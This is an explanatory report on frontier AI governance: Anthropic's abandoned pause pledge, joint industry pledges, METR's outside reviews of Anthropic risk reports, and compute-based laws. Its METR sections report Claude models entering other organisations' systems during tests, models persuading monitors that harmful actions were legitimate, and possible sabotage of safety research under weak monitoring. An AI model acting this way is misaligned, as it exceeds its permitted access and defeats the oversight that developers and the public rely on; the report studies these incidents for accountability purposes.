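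An argument about competition underlies all three. Anthropic believed that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

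Karnofsky adds a reason unrelated to rivals. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without stopping development, possibly for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. Everyone who assessed a model therefore knew that finding it had crossed a threshold would be extremely disruptive, and he thinks this was distorting the assessments. The earlier urgency was also gone. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

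Dropping the promise removed this motive to distort assessments, but Anthropic could first have tried letting someone with less at stake decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Karnofsky also says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies when he helped develop the idea in 2023. He wanted them to push companies to adopt better safeguards, give regulators something tested to build on, and spread knowledge of the risks. That may well have been his view, but it is hard to reconcile with the bold type in Anthropic's policy. He grants that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

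### What replaced it

In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most on automated AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose models reach the threshold for this capability make a strong case that even state-backed teams and malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not misuse or steal them. Anthropic itself promises only to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap and publish what it finds.

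Three kinds of promise fill the space that the pause used to occupy.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two: it had launched its ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic could easily verify both from the inside, but launching projects and writing a report do not by themselves make a model safer. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects, which should give readers more information. It has also said it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because it cannot meet it, so it could still weaken one for that reason without strictly breaking its word.

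Every three to six months, Anthropic must issue a risk report that states how much risk its models pose, whether they have crossed its thresholds, whether the company meets its own recommendations for the industry, and why the benefits justify the remaining risks. Anthropic may argue that the marginal risk is small because other developers' models are just as dangerous. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the directors. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

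Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks for published comments within 30 days. Under later revisions, the Trust has been able to request a review at any time since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has also had to disclose every redaction, but it shows the full text to at least 200 employees rather than to everyone with regular clearance.

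The policy's appendix contains promises that depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their safeguards, and delay until it does.
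- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises leave a large gap. If Anthropic were two months ahead of a rival with poor safeguards, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and its competitors would not all be safe. A close race with at least one careless developer is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a promise would matter most. This is no longer a remote concern, since Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Whether it is now committed to delay depends on what it believes about its competitors, which outsiders cannot check.

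Anthropic has since added that it remains free to pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so. Nobody could show that a company had failed to consider something, so this is close to a statement of principle.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. His best evidence is how its staff talked about the policy. After someone complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the passage in bold, and accused such critics of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

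Hubinger maintains that he was only saying where the lines were, not that they would never move. Those are different claims, but someone deciding whether to trust the company would hardly have noticed the difference. Anthropic benefited when people took the lines to be permanent, and did little to correct them.

Mowshowitz also sees a pattern that began before the policy existed, when many people understood that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Some made major life decisions on that basis, and he says the company knew this. When it did push the frontier, they heard that it had never strictly promised not to. He therefore expects people to discount its new commitments, which he describes as "only statements of intent". He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period when doing so seriously hurts the company.

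Few of these critics think Anthropic should have kept the promise simply because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it. But he argues that people who break a promise should face some consequences, even when breaking it is right, because otherwise promises stop being useful. Sam Bowman of Anthropic defended the revision as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage. Habryka answered that a commitment made to see how it goes isn't firm, so a company cannot learn which firm commitments work by trying them out in this way.

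Karnofsky thinks people should judge each change on its merits rather than assume that any loosening is dishonourable. A binding commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if its authors predicted the future well. If they predicted badly, it gets in the way of doing the right thing, and staff end up following the letter of a rule that no longer makes sense. He always saw the 2023 policy as a first version, and says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious one if he had known people would treat it as sacred.

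Both sides agree that admitting a change is better than keeping a rule on paper and quietly breaking it. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. He thinks Anthropic's decisions about Claude Opus 4.6 already depended mostly on whether its own arguments seemed reasonable.

GovAI reaches a similar view by comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it thought it would then lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception about rivals, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the assessment, prefer the third option. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they came to value the roadmap and the risk reports,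 particularly because the reports can cover models that the company uses only internally. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place.

They still have several objections. A pause would have been a credible warning because it is expensive, and a report of unacceptable risk will not get the same attention if the company carries on. Other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. Anthropic mostly sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses its own redactions. They also suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, which would have cost it little. And if the real obstacle is that companies will not act alone, they think Anthropic must, by its own reasoning, campaign harder for regulation.

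GovAI is probably right that the new policy is better than an old one that Anthropic would not have followed. But the critics are right that the old policy was a promise. A reader in 2023 could have expected Anthropic to adjust the thresholds and safeguards, since the policy said it would change, but not to remove the consequence that gave them force.

Better amendment rules would have prevented some of the damage. Under the new policy, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company doesn't have to publish the new text until the day it takes effect. Anthropic announced the February rewrite on the day it took effect, so outsiders who had relied on the pause had no chance to object while it still applied.

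### Pledges that companies make together

A joint pledge could remove the main excuse for dropping a promise, which is that rivals have not made it. The table compares three such pledges; a fourth, the Dumfries House Principles, dates only from December 2026. The White House pledge entry relies on Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Paris Call entry relies on The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

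| Pledge | Signatories | Main duties | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Publish a safety framework with thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below them | The next summit, in France (February 2025), for publishing | None |
| White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment; guard against unintended access to other systems; have independent audits; have a board committee review progress | None reported | None announced |
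| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada; ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | None | None reported |

The Seoul commitments are the strongest on paper. They set the summit in France as a deadline for publication, so anyone could see that day which companies had met it. The clause about not developing a model is as strict as Anthropic's 2023 promise. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so in practice it breaks the clause only if it admits to doing so. The signatories also created no body that could have asked Anthropic how its 2026 rewrite fitted with the commitments.

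The White House pledge is weaker on when to stop but stronger on oversight. It calls for companies to have an independent board committee review their controls and to hire an auditor. Compliance with both duties can be checked if someone outside the company can find out whether it has done these things. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it. The Straits Times reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which could partly fill this gap if it has the power to demand evidence.

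People disagree about how much a pledge like this is worth. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Pascal has the better case on penalties, since a company that ignores this pledge loses only some reputation. But Congress was deadlocked and Trump opposed legislation, so the alternative in September 2026 was probably no federal rule. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal,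 2026) notes that the agreement leaves room for a law later.

The phrase "where appropriate" in the Paris Call lets each company decide that testing was not appropriate. The promise to share alerts is more useful, because anyone who learns that a company hid a serious incident can tell that the company broke its promise.

None of the three yet does much to ease the worry about rivals. Google and Meta signed at the White House but not in Paris, and no Chinese company signed at the White House. A signature also reveals little about what a company does. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors once it has "strong evidence" that they can contain the risk. A competitor's signature on a joint statement doesn't meet that standard, but an auditor's findings might if the signatories agreed to share them with one another.

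### Rewriting a vague pledge

Put simply, one duty in the White House agreement is to ensure that models do not get into other computer systems in unintended ways. No company can guarantee that, so the pledge is either one that a signatory breaks at its first accident or, read loosely, only a promise to try. The invented version below is one that outsiders could check.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
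| Trigger | One of our models enters, or tries to enter, a computer system that belongs to someone else and is not on the written list for its task. |
| Action | We stop every copy of the model working on that task and tell the system's owner. We do not restart the task until we have closed the route and tested the repair. |
| Deadline | We stop the copies within 1 hour of detecting the event, tell the owner within 24 hours, and publish an account within 30 days. |
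| Decision-maker | The safety officer on duty orders the stop without asking anyone. Only the board's safety committee can approve a restart. |
| Evidence | We keep full records of our models' actions for two years. Each quarter an outside auditor checks a random sample of tasks and publishes the number of incidents found, even if it is zero. |
| Amendment rule | We may tighten this pledge at once. To loosen it, we publish the old and new wording and our reasons 90 days ahead. No change applies to an incident that has already happened. |

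The trigger covers only systems that belong to other people. If it also covered every internal system, agents' ordinary permission errors would keep stopping the company's work, and staff would soon look for ways around the rule. The trigger does not mention harm or the model's intentions, because a company could argue about either for months.

Different people decide when to stop and when to restart because of the problem Karnofsky described. An officer who can stop one task for a few hours does not have to worry about delaying the company by a year, and so has less reason to explain the evidence away. The committee makes the higher-stakes decision of whether to restart after more information is available.

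Suppose a model enters a supplier's server on 1 March and the company notices at 3 p.m. on 3 March. The company must stop the copies by 4 p.m. that day, tell the supplier by 3 p.m. on 4 March, and publish by 2 April. The supplier can check whether the company met the second deadline, and anyone can check the third. Only the company's records show whether it met the first, so the auditor needs access to them.

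The company might also say nothing. If the auditor samples 5% of tasks and always recognises an incident, a single hidden one has a 5% chance of coming to light. With 20 hidden incidents in separate tasks, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

So the audit would probably expose habitual concealment but would usually miss a single lapse. The public would then depend on the supplier or an employee to disclose it.

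A worse weakness is that every deadline starts when the company detects a break-in, so a company with poor monitoring would rarely have to do anything. The auditor could deal with this by staging harmless break-ins without warning and publishing how many the company noticed.

A pledge to tell a supplier about a break-in needs no exception for competition, because keeping it puts the company at little disadvantage. A promise to stop developing a model probably does need one if the company would otherwise abandon the promise under pressure. In that case, the company should put the exception next to the promise, in type of the same size, and say what evidence about its rivals it would need before using the exception.

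## Checking developers from outside

The auditor in the invented pledge above could do very little without the company's cooperation. To judge a developer's conduct, an outsider needs a promise to compare it with, evidence of what the developer did, enough access to check that evidence, independence from the developer, and freedom to publish conclusions the developer dislikes.

Access lets an outsider look for what is missing from the evidence a company hands over, which may include things the company doesn't know itself. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a batch, which the company noticed in August while assembling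 transcripts to share with METR. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing the material for an outsider was enough to expose the gap, without METR having to find it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Evaluators' independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. This is still a weaker kind of dependence, because a company may not invite back an evaluator that annoys it.

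An outside evaluator that cannot publish its findings is only advising the company. In 2023, METR staff tested GPT-4 and an early Claude under agreements that gave them no right to share their findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says those tests should not be considered audits.

### A review from start to finish

In May 2026, for example, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research.

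In this case, Anthropic worked with METR, which had already reviewed one of its earlier reports. Using a familiar reviewer saves time, but a company that picks its own reviewer can avoid the harsh ones. It is safer for someone else to choose the reviewer, or at least to approve the choice, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now does for the reviews the company's policy requires.

The two sides then agree on terms. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists its terms in an appendix. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if it had. Because the arrangement was a pilot, Anthropic could also veto the whole review. But METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

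On 6 March, Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement. It contained an internal critique of the report, some results from monitoring for faster research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also had material from its earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. The team could ask Anthropic's staff further questions in a shared chat channel.

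METR then picked out the main claims and gave each separate ratings for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and whether it agreed. Separate ratings are useful because a company can reach the right conclusion by a bad argument, and a single grade would hide this.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. This gave the company a chance to correct factual errors, but also to argue for softer wording. On 27 April METR sent two final versions, one about the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. It later published both, so readers could see which criticisms the corrections had removed, and recommended the original version. Anthropic made no redactions.

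The review took a little over seven weeks from the first documents to the final text. During that time, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first outside users, and the review did not cover that model. Outside reviews, like laboratory trials, may finish after the company has moved on to a stronger model.

### What METR found in May

Anthropic's case rested mainly on the survey, because its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. The company asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%.

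Five of the 16 first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no particular reason to think that anyone had applied pressure. But a company that questions only the people with alarming answers can shift the result in only one direction. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted this person as a "no". The survey's title named the next safety level, and its opening line told staff that Anthropic would use the survey for "ruling out or in" that level.

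METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It still accepted that the risk was very low, based on its own test results and months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. That is good evidence for a model already on sale, but a model that only the company uses has no such public record, so METR would have had to rely much more on Anthropic's argument. METR said that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and might have rated some of the flaws as critical.

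METR expected Anthropic to make a small correction, clarifying that one person had not answered, and on that basis dropped one significant criticism and one minor one from its updated version. The survey's larger faults remained. For future surveys, METR asked for more participants, neutral wording, and an answer option such as "below 1%". It also wanted Anthropic to track measures that change earlier, such as how efficient its algorithms are becoming. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report contained a leading indicator of research speed, though METR's request may not have been the reason.

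### What METR found in October

METR's next published review dealt with misalignment. Anthropic's August report had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to the outside commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could again veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Its feedback on the draft led METR to make small wording changes and improve one of its methods, but not to change any conclusion.

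Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) summarises METR's findings in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, an article on a Japanese news site. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but mainly because those models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It did not credit Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk if there had been one.

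This criticism is more serious than it sounds. Safeguards may keep a risk low as models improve, but if the risk is low only because models are weak, each new model removes some of that protection. A method that cannot detect high risk will not show when the protection is gone.

METR's main example concerned a benchmark of covert abilities, which Anthropic used to judge whether a model could evade monitoring of its internal use. METR thought the benchmark a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself. The benchmark did not test, for instance, whether a model could persuade a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and models had since used such tactics in real incidents. Some of those incidents also seemed to be of a kind that Anthropic's report had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on the report's wider argument.

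The private version of the report described past examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitors had reacted. After reading this material, METR thought that two ways a model could sabotage safety research were riskier than the public text suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. It also wanted a team to attack the monitoring system end to end, and wanted Anthropic to add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI might corrupt the company's own decisions about safety.

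Outsiders would not have known from the public report that the hidden parts made the picture worse. A reviewer can tell them this without revealing those parts, if the company cannot stop the reviewer from doing so.

### How the terms of access changed

On 15 October, five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced new terms for later work. The table compares them with earlier arrangements.

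| Work | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | The models, but not enough for a proper evaluation | Keep the findings private |
| Review of automated research, May 2026 | Private supplement and written answers | Veto or redact; did neither |
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days with the model | Edit the summary, with METR signing off the final text |
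| Review of misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the August report | Veto or redact; did neither |
| Terms announced on 15 October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk team sees them | Redact within set categories; no veto |

The September entry comes from METR (2026), which published the summary with a note on its independence. METR had more freedom over publication in a project with several companies earlier in the year. The participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide text of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though METR warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

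Under the new terms, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models, because the evaluators also work with rival companies and might leak it by accident. METR keeps the six apart from its other staff.

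Akinai explains that Anthropic still decides whether a passage falls into a category it may redact. METR can say how much access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. So a reader may learn that Anthropic cut something important without learning what it was. This is roughly what happened with METR's November assessment of research speed, though Anthropic had a broader right to redact there than under the October terms.

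Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. METR's position is weaker than an examiner's, because Anthropic let it in voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Evaluators who share an office with a company for years may also come to adopt its views, which is a known problem with bank examiners. Anthropic hopes eventually to have several evaluators with this level of access, each publishing its own analysis, which would help because they could disagree with one another.

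Funding is another weak point. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own definition of independence. Anthropic says that a pooled fund or a government should pay in the long run, but that neither source exists yet.

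Access also achieves little if nobody can repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, made this point about the new arrangement and said that the evaluators' expertise matters too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team with the same data should be able to reach the same figure, but so far only METR has such deep access.

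### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Most developers have nobody like METR inside, so researchers have to judge them by what they publish. The most direct study of this kind is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the Biden administration on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang and colleagues broke these promises down into 30 indicators and scored each company on its publicly disclosed behaviour.

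The average score was 53%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI safety. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Apple signed a year after the first companies, so it had less time to act. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found nothing public. The 53% therefore measures how much of each promise an outsider could confirm, and some companies will have done more than they disclosed. A company may have good reasons to say little about how it guards its weights, but these only partly excuse its silence, because it can name the standard it meets, or have an auditor confirm it, without revealing details that would help thieves.

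The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, covers more topics. For its December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

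These grades combine what companies did with what the experts think they should do. A company could keep every promise and still get a D because it had promised too little. The institute's view of the danger probably influences the choice of indicators, so the index is better for comparing companies than for deciding whether any of them has broken a promise.

Two assessments cover the promises themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation SaferAI, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. In material for its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) scored five companies, including Meta and xAI, on whether they promise not to interfere with the findings of outside testers looking for unknown risks, and all five scored zero. METR's experience since then suggests that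 Anthropic, at least, now interferes less than it could, but in October Anthropic still held a veto over one review.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google and its critics agree on almost every fact about the 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they dispute whether Google kept a promise. Google had told the White House that it would publish reports on its significant new public models, covering their safety tests and limitations. It also signed the Seoul commitments. On 25 March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report. Within days, anyone could use the model for free in Google's app.

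Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It published a six-page model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Outside experts complained that the card contained little about safety testing and did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. A full technical report followed in June.

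In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

Google's answer about testing may well be true, but the complaint was that nobody outside the company could see the results. Its answer about timing depends on what counts as a "release", which the promises did not define. A company does need some way to try out unfinished models, but a model open to the whole public can do harm whatever its label. The delay also mattered in practice, because the June report disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which defenders would have benefited from knowing in March.

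California has since dealt with part of this problem through SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. Deployment means making the model available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google could argue that an experimental release fits that exception, but it would have to persuade the state's attorney general that it offered the model to millions of people in a free app mainly to develop or evaluate it.

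### How the law sorts developers

Lawmakers need a way to exempt companies that are far from dangerous capabilities. The European Union, California and New York all base the exemption mainly on the computing power used to train a model, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Law | Whom the main duties cover | In force | Maximum penalty |
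|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on "systemic risk" | Developers of models with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
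| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same two tests as California | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU presumes that a model has dangerous abilities if its training compute reaches 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, but may argue that its model does not have those abilities. The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold. Covered developers have to test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which experts drew up with the Commission's support. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes a safety framework and sends the Commission a report on each model. It also brings in outside evaluators, unless the model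 is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

California requires less. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and send California summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but don't have enough revenue to count as large have lighter duties. New York's law is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports.

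A company with annual sales of $50 billion would pay at most $1 million for one violation in California, but could owe the EU up to $1.5 billion. A California fine matters mainly because it comes with a public finding that the company broke the law.

California's SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable by allowing the state to fine a company for ignoring its own framework, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate document for its legal duties, which it calls the "frontier compliance framework". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that this document is weaker than Anthropic's policy and contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the document as necessary for flexibility and says Anthropic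 argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Even so, the weaker document is the one that determines what Anthropic can be fined for.

### Computing power as a measure of distance

For a dense language model, a common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words of training text

where "words" are really tokens, the short pieces into which a model splits text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about

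6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, just under the EU's line. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

This figure is convenient for lawmakers. A company knows it before training starts, so it can tell whether the law will apply. It already keeps the records because it pays for the chips. Nobody has to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability or worry that a model has a hidden one. The figure also exempts almost every small business, since training runs on this scale are very expensive.

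But it measures what went into a model, and the danger depends on what comes out. The 100-billion-parameter model does not become hazardous because it reads a third more text. Better algorithms make the problem worse over time. If they become 3 times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example of a normal year, then a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

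in three years. A developer could then match today's California-regulated models while staying below even the EU's line. The whole tenfold gap between the two laws is worth about two years of such progress.

A developer can make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools or more time to work, neither of which adds to its training compute. It can also train a model with little compute by using a stronger model's answers. Training compute is a poor guide to small models specialised in biology, which METR's template for smaller companies screens for separately.

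California's revenue test instead measures whether a company can afford the paperwork, which has little to do with how close it is to developing dangerous capabilities. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could build one of the most capable models in the world and avoid the main duties. Affiliated companies' revenue also counts, so a large retailer that trained a big but mediocre model would have the same duties as OpenAI.

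The European Commission can amend the EU threshold, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Raising a threshold as chips get cheaper would exempt companies that are falling behind the frontier, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models that a fixed threshold already misses.

### The first year of SB 53

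*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, assesses California's SB 53 a year after it passed. It presents the law as a response to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, but gives public bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. Lawmakers can then use what everyone learns to write later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

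The authors consider the law a critical first step, but say California still needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models. The state must also ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several basic choices about implementation will shape the law for years, such as how much detail a framework must contain and which incident reports officials should look at first.

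So far, regulators mostly have to trust what companies tell them. SB 53 requires a company to say how it uses outside evaluators but does not require it to use any. If Anthropic had submitted its February survey to California rather than to METR, an official would have needed METR's expertise to spot what was wrong with it. Few people have that expertise, and the companies compete to hire them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Anthropic, and another co-author, Michael Chen, has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports.

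The law also may not last in its present form. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic drafted a federal bill, leaked in the autumn, that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Critics object that such laws burden companies that are nowhere near developing a dangerous capability. The large retailer, for example, would have to write a framework, publish reports and set up a whistleblower channel because of a model that leading developers had surpassed years earlier. If the thresholds stay fixed while computing power gets cheaper, more companies like this will cross them every year.

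The strength of this objection depends on the duty. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to write down which dangers it has considered and to report serious accidents. Under the earlier rule for weighing precautions, both would be worth doing even if the chance of danger were low. Outside evaluation costs much more. The objection therefore carries more weight against the EU's rules, which have a compute threshold ten times lower and no revenue test, although a developer there can argue that its model should not be covered.

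A better law would use computing power only to decide who has to run tests, and use the results to decide who has to do anything expensive. The retailer would run some benchmarks, show that its model was well behind those already judged safe, and have nothing more to do until its next model. A developer whose model did well on the tests would need an outside review like METR's, whatever its revenue.

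Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for outside scrutiny that increases with risk, and for mandatory government testing before the release of models that define the frontier. Microsoft is a developer and a major seller of computing power, so it has an interest in which models must be tested. If testing began only shortly before release, it would miss models that developers were already using internally.

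## Deciding whether to slow down when rivals do not

A developer that expects a dangerous capability to arrive before its safeguards are ready has to decide how fast to go, and the best speed depends partly on what its rivals do. It has five main choices.

| Choice | What it costs the developer | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Nothing at first; a share of the blame and the damage if something goes wrong | Keeps its revenue, its influence and the best models for safety research |
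| Delay release | Sales, and perhaps customers who move to a rival | Protects the public while staff finish the filters, but the model can still be stolen or misbehave inside the company |
| Delay training | Part of its lead | Postpones the danger itself, including the danger from internal use |
| Stop and help a rival | Its independence and most of its value to shareholders | Removes one competitor and lengthens the leader's lead, which helps if the leader is careful |
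| Seek a joint halt | Months of negotiation and some legal risk | Slows everyone, so nobody loses ground, unless an important developer stays out or cheats |

Delaying a model's release does little to limit automated AI research, because the company can use the model for its own research as soon as the model works.

### A race in which cutting corners helps

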